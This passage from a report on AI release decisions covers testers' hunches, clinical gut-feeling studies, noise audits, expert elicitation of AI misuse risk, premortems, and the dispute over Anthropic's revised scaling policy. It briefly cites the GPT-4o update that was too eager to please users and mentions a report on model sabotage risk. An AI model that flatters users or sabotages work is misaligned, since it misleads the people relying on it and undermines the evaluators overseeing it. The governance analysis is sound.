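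A company can judge how strongly a warning indicates a fault only if it knows how often the warning occurs when nothing is wrong. The likelihood ratio measures this strength by dividing the share of faulty cases that produce the warning by the share of sound cases that produce it. A ratio of 1 means the warning carries no information. The company can update its probability of a fault by converting it to odds, multiplying the odds by the ratio and converting the result back.

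Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault that the automated tests missed, so the odds of a fault are 1 to 9. Two testers each flag 60% of the faulty updates, but the selective tester flags 5% of the sound ones, while the anxious tester flags 40%. The selective tester is 12 times as likely to flag a faulty update as a sound one, so a flag from that tester raises the odds of a fault to 12 to 9, a probability of 57%. The anxious tester is only 1.5 times as likely, so a flag raises the odds to just 1.5 to 9, a probability of 14%.

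| In 1,000 invented updates | Selective tester | Anxious tester |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty updates flagged | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Sound updates flagged | 45 of 900 | 360 of 900 |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 12 | 1.5 |
| Chance of a fault after a flag | 57% | 14% |
| Chance of a fault without a flag | 4.5% | 6.9% |

Both testers catch the same faults, so a company that reviewed only its failed launches would think they were equally good. They differ only in how they judge updates without faults, which nobody investigates afterward.

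### Gut feelings in medicine

*Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, a 2012 BMJ study by Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, counted the false alarms from doctors' gut feelings. It covered 3,890 children with acute illnesses who saw family doctors or pediatricians in Flanders, Belgium. At the end of each visit, before any further tests, the doctors recorded whether the illness seemed serious from the child's history and examination. They also recorded any gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they didn't know why.

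In 3,369 of the children, the illness did not seem serious, but six of them later went into the hospital with a serious infection. Doctors had a gut feeling about two of the six and roughly 44 of the rest. That gives a likelihood ratio of 25.5, about twice that of the selective tester in the example. Serious infections were so rare, however, that a child had only about a 4% chance of one even when the doctor had a gut feeling.

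The ratio is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.9 to 82, because it depends on two correct alarms. Doctors referred children more often when they had a gut feeling, and the extra hospital tests may have made a diagnosis more likely. More experienced doctors had fewer gut feelings, and theirs were no more accurate. Some doctors also overrode the warning, as OpenAI did. Of the 21 children in the whole study who went into the hospital with a serious infection, nine were not referred at the first visit, and doctors had a gut feeling about four of those nine.

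A larger study in England found a much weaker signal. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018) followed 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections. Clinicians had a gut feeling that something was wrong with 20% of them, compared with 3% in Belgium. Hospitals admitted 1.8% of the children the clinicians felt uneasy about within 30 days and 0.7% of the others, which works out to a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. That link disappeared once the researchers accounted for wheezing and other signs that anyone could check. The clinicians acted on their feelings, prescribing antibiotics to 82% of the children they felt uneasy about and 26% of the rest. If the antibiotics kept some children out of the hospital, the study understates how accurate the feelings were, although Turnbull and colleagues cite research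 in which antibiotics did not reduce admissions.

The English clinicians probably interpreted "gut feeling" more broadly, as a sense that the child was quite ill. But the researchers still found no link with admission when they looked only at gut feelings about children whose illness seemed mild, though there were few such cases. *Value of parental concern and clinician’s gut feeling* also found that gut feelings were of limited use in predicting serious bacterial infection, especially when they came from trainees. A release team should therefore ask testers a narrow question, such as whether they sense a fault that the tests have missed, and should not assume that the answers will be as informative as those in Belgium.

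### Nurses' worry

The evidence for nurses is stronger. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (*The fifth vital sign?*, 2019) asked nurses on four wards at the Mayo Clinic to rate their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift and whenever it changed. The study covered more than 31,000 patient-shifts. The likelihood ratio for a move to intensive care within 24 hours was 17.8 for a rating of 3 or 4, and 40.4 for a rating of 4. The daily risk of such a move was 0.15% for an average patient, 2.6% for a patient rated 3 or 4, and 5.8% for a patient rated 4.

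Most of the patients who worried the nurses did not need intensive care, but many may still have been getting worse. Reviewers who did not know the ratings examined 492 cases in which nurses had suspected this, and they agreed with the nurses in 77% of them. The figure was 68% for nurses with less than a year's experience and 79% for the others. Nurses meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition better than most AI testers do, because they watch many patients closely and soon learn which ones deteriorate.

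The nurses' ratings combined intuition with ordinary reasoning, so they do not measure hunches alone. They came from carefully selected nurses at one hospital. Worried nurses nearly always called a doctor or another clinician, and some of those calls may have led to the transfers that the ratings appeared to predict.

Predicting trouble is useful only if someone can act on the prediction. Many hospitals let a nurse call an emergency team out of worry alone, even if the patient's vital signs are normal. *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes* (Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,634 calls to the emergency team at a Brazilian hospital. Worry alone prompted 27% of the calls, and 40% of those patients moved to intensive care, compared with 50% when abnormal vital signs alone prompted the call. The nurses may have caught problems early enough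 to avoid some transfers, or their patients may have been less ill. The study can't distinguish these explanations, although its title suggests that calls prompted by worry improve outcomes.

Trials of the emergency teams have had mixed results. *The impact of changes in intensive care organization on patient outcome* describes a randomized Australian trial in which introducing such teams did not significantly reduce unexpected deaths, cardiac arrests or unplanned intensive care admissions. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* points out that the trial's 23 hospitals were too few to detect a modest benefit. A smaller trial of a nurse-led service found fewer deaths. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 18 studies and concluded that nobody yet knew whether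 adding worry to the reasons for calling a team improved patients' outcomes.

The same review suggests that people can explain much of their unease if asked. Douw and colleagues sorted the signs behind nurses' worry into ten groups, including agitation, changes in breathing and a recovery not going as expected. Only one group was a feeling with no reason attached.

England has gone further with Martha's Rule, which the health service introduced after a patient named Martha Mills died. Staff, patients and relatives can demand a review by a different team if they think a patient is getting worse and nobody is responding. NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) reports 13,481 calls in 19 months. Staff made 1,937 of them, and 60% of the staff calls concerned a patient who was acutely deteriorating, compared with 29% of relatives' calls.

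Hospitals also use early warning scores, which combine measurements such as heart rate and temperature. Hospitals had recorded a score before 2,255 of the deterioration calls made between June 2025 and March 2026, and in 81% of those cases the score would not have triggered a review. Most of these patients then got a change in treatment or a transfer, so people were noticing things that the score missed. NHS England had no comparison group, so the figures do not show how many patients would have come to harm without the calls.

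### Searching for the cause

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) includes a procedure for handling unease, as a small part of a larger method for checking whether the person approving a release understands the safety case. That person writes down any sense that something is wrong with the argument, then looks for a cause, such as an unexamined assumption or an awkward fact that someone played down. If the search dispels the unease, the person records it as resolved. Otherwise it becomes a defeater, which is a reason that would undermine a claim in the safety case if it were true.

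Barrett and colleagues designed this search for decision-makers who are uneasy about an argument, but a team could also use it when a tester is uneasy about a model. Before the GPT-4o launch, a tester might have written that the new version seemed too eager to please. A colleague could then have given the old and new versions the same few hundred prompts, including bad business ideas and false claims, and counted how often each version agreed. The team would also have examined the argument for launching, which assumed that users' approval was a good measure of the model's behavior. If the new version had agreed much more often, the team would have had a specific defeater to answer instead of having to weigh a tester's feeling against the measured results.

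Nobody has tested whether the procedure works. Four people tried the larger method for 12 weeks on a fictional robotics company and found that it exposed gaps in their own understanding. They did not measure whether recording unease uncovers real faults or leads to better decisions.

A simpler rule would pause a release whenever any expert flags a concern. It would have stopped the GPT-4o update, and managers could not override it by pointing to good test results. But false alarms become more likely as more people get the power to pause a release. If ten testers each flag 5% of sound updates, independently of one another, at least one of them will flag a sound update 40% of the time. If they each flag 40%, almost every sound update would be paused. Real testers influence one another and notice the same things, so the true figures would be somewhat lower. The rule is also meant to catch vague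 feelings that something is wrong, but testers may keep these to themselves if mentioning them would hold up their colleagues' work.

The doctors in Belgium faced a similar choice. Van den Bruel and colleagues warned that if inexperienced doctors referred every child they had a gut feeling about, emergency departments could get many unnecessary visits. They recommended that a gut feeling always lead to a full examination, advice from a more experienced clinician and clear instructions to the parents about what to watch for.

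A team in a hurry can do the search badly and declare the matter resolved. To prevent this, someone outside the launch team should lead the search, as under Martha's Rule, and the tester who raised the concern should say whether the explanation accounts for what they noticed. The company should also delay the release for a short, fixed period while the search goes on. Delaying a routine update like the one to GPT-4o by a few days would have done little harm. If the search ends without an answer, the next step depends on how bad the suspected fault could be and whether the company could undo the launch.

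The log of resolved concerns would supply the record of false alarms missing from the GPT-4o case. For the log to work, every tester has to answer the same yes-or-no question before every release, ideally before seeing the test scores, so the company also knows when nobody felt uneasy. After 20 sound updates, the selective tester in the invented example would have raised about one false alarm and the anxious tester about eight, enough to start telling them apart. Learning what share of serious faults each tester catches would take much longer, because those faults are rarer. The company should also recheck resolved concerns after a few weeks of public use, in case the search missed something.

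## Collecting and combining the judgments of several experts

Testers of the same model may disagree about whether something is wrong with it, and evaluators may disagree about what the same results mean. Kahneman uses the word "noise" for this unwanted variation between judgments of the same case, and distinguishes it from bias, which is the average error. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, he gives the example of several people estimating how long a kitchen renovation will take. The bias is how far off their average guess is, and the noise is how much their guesses vary.

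If five evaluators all put a risk at 5% when it is really 20%, their estimates have no noise but a large bias. If they instead answer 2%, 8%, 15%, 30% and 45%, their average is right, but a company that asked only one of them could be badly misled. The average squared error of a set of estimates equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the estimates. Reducing noise therefore makes individual judgments more accurate even if nobody can measure the bias, as long as the bias does not grow.

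### Measuring noise

Organizations seldom notice noise because they rarely ask two people to judge the same case. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016), in *Noise*, describe a financial firm that discovered the problem when a customer accidentally sent the same application to two offices and got very different quotes. In a noise audit, an organization deliberately has several professionals judge the same cases separately, then compares their answers.

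Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem noise* describes an audit that Kahneman ran in 2015 with 48 underwriters at a large insurance company. Executives expected the underwriters' prices for the same risk to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. Premiums of $9,500 and $16,700, for example, differ by 55% of their average. Errors in opposite directions do not cancel out, because a price that is too low may lose the insurer money and one that is too high may lose it the customer.

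An AI company could audit its evaluators by taking the evidence from a past release, removing the conclusion, and asking ten of them separately for the probability that the model was above the threshold. Their answers might vary widely, since safety researchers in the TASTE experiment agreed only slightly more often than chance about which of two research proposals was better. Because the audit only compares the evaluators' answers with each other, it doesn't require knowing the correct answer, which is rare in this field, but it also can't detect a mistake that all the evaluators share.

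### Private estimates before discussion

The simplest way to use several judgments is to collect them before the evaluators can influence each other. A coordinator writes one precise question, and each evaluator privately submits a number with reasons. The group discusses the answers only after the coordinator has revealed them all at once.

Suppose five evaluators each estimate the chance that a model is above a threshold. The table compares their private estimates with the ones they would give if the most senior evaluator spoke first and everyone else moved halfway toward that person's figure.

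| Invented example | Private estimate | Senior evaluator speaks first |
|---|---|---|
| Senior evaluator | 10% | 10% |
| Second evaluator | 15% | 12.5% |
| Third evaluator | 20% | 15% |
| Fourth evaluator | 30% | 20% |
| Fifth evaluator | 75% | 42.5% |
| Mean | 30% | 20% |
| Median | 20% | 15% |

The mean falls by a third although nobody has seen any new evidence. The answers are also closer together, so an executive might trust them more.

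The mean and median of the private answers differ because the fifth evaluator's answer is extreme. The group should find out why before choosing between the two. If the evaluator misread the question, the median is better because it ignores how extreme the answer is. But if the evaluator saw the model succeed after someone repaired a broken tool, the median discards the group's most important evidence.

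Averaging private estimates has a mathematical advantage because the squared error of the mean always equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their estimates. In this example, the mean's Brier score is 0.055 better than the evaluators' average score, whether or not the model turns out to be above the threshold. After the senior evaluator speaks first, this advantage shrinks to about 0.014, so the group has mostly lost the benefit of asking five people. It could still do better by following the senior evaluator if that person happens to be right.

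The evidence that collecting answers privately improves decisions by itself is less direct. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* argues that impressions from the first minutes of a meeting strongly affect its outcome, but supports this mainly with research on hiring and individual bias. The best tests of group estimates include private answers as one step in a longer procedure, so they do not show how much that step contributes.

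### Why more colleagues may add little

Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but it cannot remove errors that everyone shares. If n people make judgments whose errors each have variance σ², and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, the variance of their average is

σ²[(1−ρ)/n + ρ].

As the group grows, the first part shrinks but the second part, ρσ², stays the same. The next table shows the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of the group's average if each evaluator's error has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

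| Number of evaluators | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Some shared error (ρ = 0.2) | Mostly shared error (ρ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 12.0 | 16.5 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 9.8 | 15.7 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 8.9 | 15.5 |

When the correlation between evaluators' errors (ρ) is 0.6, going from five evaluators to 20 reduces the typical error by less than one point. Five evaluators whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are more accurate together than any number with a correlation of 0.6. By the same formula, if the errors of the 18 employees in Anthropic's Opus 4.5 survey had a correlation of 0.5, the group was equivalent to just under two independent judges.

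Shared errors also make a group look more reliable than it is. The variance among its members' judgments averages only σ²(1−ρ). At a correlation of 0.6, five evaluators' judgments would typically have a standard deviation of about 12.6 points, while their average would be off by 16.5 points. Compared with independent evaluators, they would disagree less even though their average would be less accurate.

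Evaluators who read the same scores from the same prompts and assume the same attacker will probably make highly correlated errors. A company can reduce the correlation by having a second team run its own tests, or by asking an outsider who works from different evidence. One such outsider may improve the combined judgment more than ten extra colleagues reading the original report would.

### Scoring separate questions before the verdict

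Even when evaluators work alone, one striking result can influence how they interpret the rest of the evidence. Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony designed the mediating assessments protocol to prevent this. It breaks a decision into a few separate questions, and people score all of them before reaching an overall verdict.

For a release judgment, the team would choose the questions before seeing the results. It might ask how thoroughly the tests drew out the model's abilities, how much the model helped people in trials, how well it recovered from its own mistakes and how well the safeguards would resist a determined attacker. Different people would score each question using only the evidence that bears on it. Lovallo suggests basing each score on how strongly that evidence supports or weighs against the decision, regardless of how important the topic is. For recurring decisions, he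 recommends ranking the case against earlier ones, because a word such as "strong" can mean different things to different people. An evaluator could say that a model's safeguards held up better than those of eight of the last ten releases.

At the meeting, the group goes through the questions in order and accepts or changes each score. Nobody comments on the release as a whole until everyone can see all the scores, unless someone finds a fact that is enough by itself to settle the decision. The group then discusses the overall decision and votes. The protocol has no formula for weighting the scores, because its designers wanted people to be able to use their intuition after looking at each part of the evidence.

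The best evidence for this approach comes from interviews. In 1956 Kahneman replaced the Israeli army's overall ratings of recruits with separate scores for six traits, such as punctuality and sense of duty. A simple average of the six predicted recruits' later performance better than the interviewers' overall impressions had. An intuitive rating made after the six scores also helped, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions. Lovallo adds that dozens of hiring studies have found structured interviews more accurate than unstructured ones.

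There is much less evidence for the full protocol. A venture capital firm that adopted it said it saved time and led to distinctly better decisions on several investments, but these are the opinions of people who had chosen to use it. Lovallo concedes that "quantitative effects will take years to assess". Hiring is also an easier case than releasing a model, since an employer sees many candidates and can later check how they perform. Separate scores are less independent than they look if several rely on the same badly run test.

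### Delphi rounds and the IDEA protocol

In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously and give reasons, a coordinator sends everyone a summary, and the experts revise their answers. They may repeat this several times. Because the answers are anonymous, experts can change their minds more easily and are less likely to defer to the most senior person.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) adds a discussion among the experts. As Hemming describes it in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, a varied group of experts study the problem separately and give private first estimates. They see how their answers compare, discuss the differences with a facilitator and then privately give second estimates, which the coordinator combines mathematically.

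For each quantity, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. Thinking about both extremes is meant to make them less overconfident. The experts then hold a discussion to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that they do not have to agree, or even change their first estimates.

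The main field test of the IDEA protocol is *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018). The researchers randomly assigned 76 people with varying knowledge of the Great Barrier Reef to eight groups and asked them to estimate 14 future physical and biological events there. They later compared the answers with what happened and concluded that the protocol could improve judgments. This is better evidence than a survey of user satisfaction. But all the participants used the protocol's question format, so the test does not show how the protocol compares with an ordinary well-run meeting. The events could also be observed soon afterwards, which is seldom possible for severe misuse of AI.

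### What happened when experts used these methods on AI risk

In a small pilot of the IDEA protocol, discussion brought estimates within the same group closer together, while the estimates of two groups moved further apart. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, in which cybersecurity experts estimated how much a language model would help a criminal group create working malware. The experts started from a 25% chance of success without AI. For each of five increasingly difficult hacking exercises, they then estimated the chance of success if that exercise were the hardest the model could solve. They had 15 minutes per exercise, including five for discussion.

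The published estimates show that discussion can help experts within a group agree, but can also widen the gap between groups. On the easiest exercise, one expert privately answered 75% while the other two in the group said about 25%. After discussion, that expert's answer dropped to 30%. On the fourth exercise, the highest and lowest answers in Group A were 20 points apart before discussion and five points apart afterward. But Group A's average rose from 52% to 58% while Group B's stayed at about 33%, so the gap between the groups grew from 18 points to 25. On the hardest exercise, the groups finished at 72% and 38%.

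Each group had settled on its own explanation. Group A thought many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard exercises would help them a great deal. Group B thought the exercises were tidy puzzles and that real malware development was much messier. The published results for the last three exercises include only five people's answers, because the researchers removed those of two experts who had misread the question, so they provide little evidence about the actual risk. They do suggest that agreement within one group is weak evidence. A company could hold two separate discussions of the same results and use further tests to investigate any disagreement between them.

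A later study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), asked nine experts about a ransomware attack on a small business, again with two rounds of estimates and a discussion in between. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the model's assumed ability rose. They may have disagreed less about probabilities partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

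The researchers also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they might if they took their colleagues' views seriously. The two were closely linked for some experts (a correlation of 0.8) but barely linked for others (0.08). One expert's estimate of a risk factor with AI was a third of its value without AI, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures yet.

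A much larger Delphi study did not resolve the most important disagreement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw the spread of answers and one another's anonymous comments. On average, they gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no additional measures. The study's definition of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

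The 95% confidence interval around that figure, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the panel's average, and individual answers varied much more. Saeri and colleagues report that experts "diverge sharply" on the chance of catastrophe, and say the Delphi method "exposes rather than resolves" this disagreement. The average may be too high, because people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be unusually worried about them.

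The same study separates disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. Better evidence could show who is exposed to a risk, but it cannot settle who ought to be responsible for it. Evaluators should do the same when they combine estimates. They can sensibly average their views on whether a model is above a threshold, but if they included views on how much risk is acceptable in that average, the result would not measure either one.

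### Panels of AI models and the demand for confidence

Because human panels are slow and expensive, some researchers have used language models to simulate the experts. Murray and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional personas for the ransomware study. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the human experts did.

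Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini in 40 roles, from economist to futurist, and ran up to five rounds, stopping once the copies roughly agreed. Anyone can repeat this procedure, which is an advantage over a private meeting. But 50 copies of one model have the same training and probably many of the same errors, so the correlation formula suggests they add far less than 50 separate judges would. A panel of models from several developers might do better, though these also learn from much of the same text.

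The same paper calculates how sure experts would need to be about each part of a safety case. One small piece of an argument had seven parts that all had to hold, so 95% confidence in the whole piece required 99.3% confidence in each part. The calculation treats the parts as independent, and an argument with several separate lines of support could reach 95% with less confidence in each part. Still, experts whose estimates of the same probability range from 38% to 75%, as they did in the malware pilot, are far from being able to certify 99.3%.

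It is unclear whether any company has published the separate estimates its evaluators made before discussing a release. The Claude system cards include some individual ratings, such as the three chemists' ratings of Mythos 5.1, but these describe how useful the model was to each person and don't show how far the people judging the threshold disagreed. A company could publish its evaluators' separate estimates without names, so that readers know whether a finding that a model fell short of the threshold was nearly unanimous or a close call.

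### Imagining that the decision has failed

Once a group has reached a tentative decision, it can use a premortem to look for problems. The leader asks everyone to imagine that the release has gone badly wrong. Members privately write down why, then take turns reading out one reason at a time until the list is complete. The team uses the list to change the plan. Klein (2007) argues in *Performing a Project Premortem* that this makes it safe for people with doubts to speak, because everyone has been asked to find problems.

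Klein cites a 1989 study in which imagining that an event had already happened made people 30% better at identifying reasons for it. Collins's *The premortem* summarizes a more direct 2010 test, in which Veinott and colleagues asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, each using one of five methods. The premortem reduced students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing only its drawbacks or listing both its advantages and drawbacks.

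The experiment measured confidence, not the quality of decisions. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people started out overconfident, and a premortem could also lead a team to abandon a sound release. The students had no experience of managing an outbreak and no stake in the plan, whereas evaluators may have spent months on a model that their employer wants to launch.

When the students then suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. This fits Kahneman's guess that premortems usually lead people to adjust a plan rather than abandon it. A release team might imagine an attacker getting past its filters, add another filter and feel reassured without testing whether the new one works. To prevent this, the team could stop after listing the reasons for failure and have each member privately estimate the chance of a serious problem. Members would revise their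 estimates only after someone had tested the fixes.

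## How thresholds, checklists and written safety arguments change decisions

A premortem helps only if someone holds one and the people in charge act on the results, so companies also rely on tools that are meant to work regardless of who makes the decision. A capability threshold commits the company to a response before anyone sees the test results. A checklist catches steps that people forget, and a safety case puts the reasoning in writing so that others can challenge it. All three can change a release judgment, but they can also become paperwork that doesn't affect it.

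### Thresholds as if-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea behind capability thresholds in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explains that idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. His main example is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may release such a model only if a determined person would reliably fail to get this advice from it, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not release or keep the model.

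People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can still agree to this kind of promise. Someone who expects it in two years gets safeguards soon, while someone who expects it in decades gives up little beyond the cost of testing. The promise also gives the company a list of what to build and a reason to start early.

Testing for the capability is the hard part, because evaluators can use only harmless or easier versions of the task. To improve these tests, Karnofsky suggests having a human expert stand in for a future model and answer participants' questions by chat, while a control group works without the expert. This would show which steps need expert help, and evaluators could turn the transcripts into quick automated tests. An easy test can show only that a model is far from the threshold, so he recommends starting safeguards when the tests suggest that the capability is near.

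### How Anthropic's thresholds changed

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined until the company knew more. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. When the evidence was unclear, the policy required staff to treat a model as over a threshold unless they could show that it was far enough below. Anthropic therefore switched on its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution in May 2025.

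Version 2.2 let staff rule out both AI research thresholds by showing that a model could not complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic had to begin testing for the thresholds themselves by the time a model could complete such tasks.

Within about seven months, Anthropic could no longer use scores alone to judge whether its models had crossed a research threshold. In November 2025, Opus 4.5 did well enough on the benchmarks that Anthropic turned to its survey of 18 employees. The following February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower research threshold, but said ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Rather than rely on those assessments alone, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. By June, Mythos 5 had passed nearly all the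 automated tasks, so Anthropic no longer relied on them.

In practice, the cut-offs could only help Anthropic rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. When models began to pass them, Anthropic looked for other evidence and each time concluded that the model was still below the threshold. That was defensible, because the tasks were much easier than a researcher's work, but it means that no score on them would have led Anthropic to decide that a model had crossed.

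Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic keeps its existing safeguards but no longer promises to pause if future ones aren't ready. For each threshold, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, but it doesn't specify how. Anthropic had come to consider fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". It now includes its own assessments in the regular Risk Reports.

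Some if-then commitments remain, but they depend on what other companies do. If Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, it will delay a highly capable model until it can make the strong argument. If all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments of their own, it will delay until its protections match theirs. Neither commitment applies when a competitor with weak protections is close behind.

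The threshold for AI research has changed more than once.

| Version | What a model must do to cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025), lower threshold | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic |
| 2.2 (May 2025), upper threshold | Dramatically accelerate the growth of effective computing power |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Be able to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
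| 3.4 (July 2026) | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or plausibly cause a doubling in the pace of AI progress that seems likely to lead to further acceleration |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the doubling with an example. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, their combined effect grows ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, giving 81-fold growth. The July revision also settles a case that staff had argued about, in which AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other causes of progress fade and the overall pace stays level. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold. It says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI and "has proven difficult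 to operationalize".

If staff were unsure whether a model had crossed the research threshold, stronger safeguards used to apply automatically. Under the wording of version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if Anthropic determines that it has, so someone now has to decide that the doubt warrants stronger safeguards.

### The dispute over the rewrite

Karnofsky led the rewrite and defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons than they would otherwise have been. Researchers prioritized the filters that provide this protection largely because of pressure from the policy, which also helped persuade busy teams across the company to build the filters into products, keep them running and deal with customers' complaints. Karnofsky is less sure that the result was worth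 so much effort. He also worries that the policy's focus on protecting model weights drew attention away from duller security work.

His main objection is to the higher levels. The old policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect its weights from governments once models reached the next thresholds, which the company's leaders thought could well happen within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, while competitors carried on. He also felt that the prospect of a pause was distorting the company's risk assessments. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research group GovAI explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that if declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would force a pause, the company has a reason not to declare it.

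Smaller rules also had unwanted effects. Anthropic found that requiring tests every three months made teams favor frequent tests over thorough ones. In a review of its first year under the policy, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that the extra time had made the tests better.

Zvi Mowshowitz gives the critics' case in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that Anthropic promises to make a strong argument and also decides whether the argument is strong. He thinks a company can always persuade itself if a release matters enough. The old levels were valuable to outsiders because they constrained the company, or at least forced it to admit when it had broken its word. He also objects that the new policy has no gate before release. The Responsible Scaling Officer must still approve each launch, but the policy names no test result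 that would require a refusal.

Other critics think Anthropic broke a promise. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, one says that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and another says that people had chosen careers because of it. Karnofsky replies that his writing on such commitments had always discussed escape clauses for when competitors press ahead. Williams and Freund confirm that the old policy had such a clause in a footnote. In their view, Anthropic used to start with strong future protections that it could weaken if others didn't match them, and it now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

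Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. They still object that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. They suggest it could easily have promised more, for example by requiring the board to approve any release above a certain level of capability.

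The defenders are right that fixed levels had stopped working, since models passed the tests and nobody could specify the later safeguards in advance. But that doesn't show that arguments judged by the company itself will work better. Anthropic could have dropped the fixed tests and lists of controls and still kept its old rule for unclear evidence at every threshold, because the rule didn't depend on them. It would then have had to accept delays whenever the evidence was unclear, even with competitors close behind. Much of the dispute is therefore about who should bear the consequences of doubt. Anthropic says that third parties should ultimately decide whether a company's safety arguments are good enough.

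### What checklists change

Anthropic's 2024 review also found that some of its tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Staff knew these techniques but had not used them in every test, which is the kind of omission checklists are meant to catch.

The best-studied example comes from surgery. The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through aloud before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm who the patient is and where to operate, check whether the patient has had antibiotics, introduce themselves and count the sponges. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested it in eight hospitals around the world in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009). *Introduction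 of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with the three months after.

| | Eight hospitals, 2009 | Ontario, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

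Both improvements were statistically significant in the eight hospitals, but neither was significant in Ontario. The odds of death in Ontario fell by 9%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. The data are consistent with a modest benefit but rule out anything close to the earlier study's halving of deaths.

Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve, since their death rate before the checklist was already lower than the rate in the 2009 study's eight hospitals after it. That cannot be the whole explanation, because complications also fell in that study's four richer cities, from 10.3% to 7.1%. The Ontario researchers took complications from administrative records, which omit many that a trained observer would note but seldom omit deaths. The 2009 study may also have overstated the checklist's effect, because it had no control group, the staff knew that researchers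 were watching, and there were few deaths to compare, about 56 before the checklist and about 32 after.

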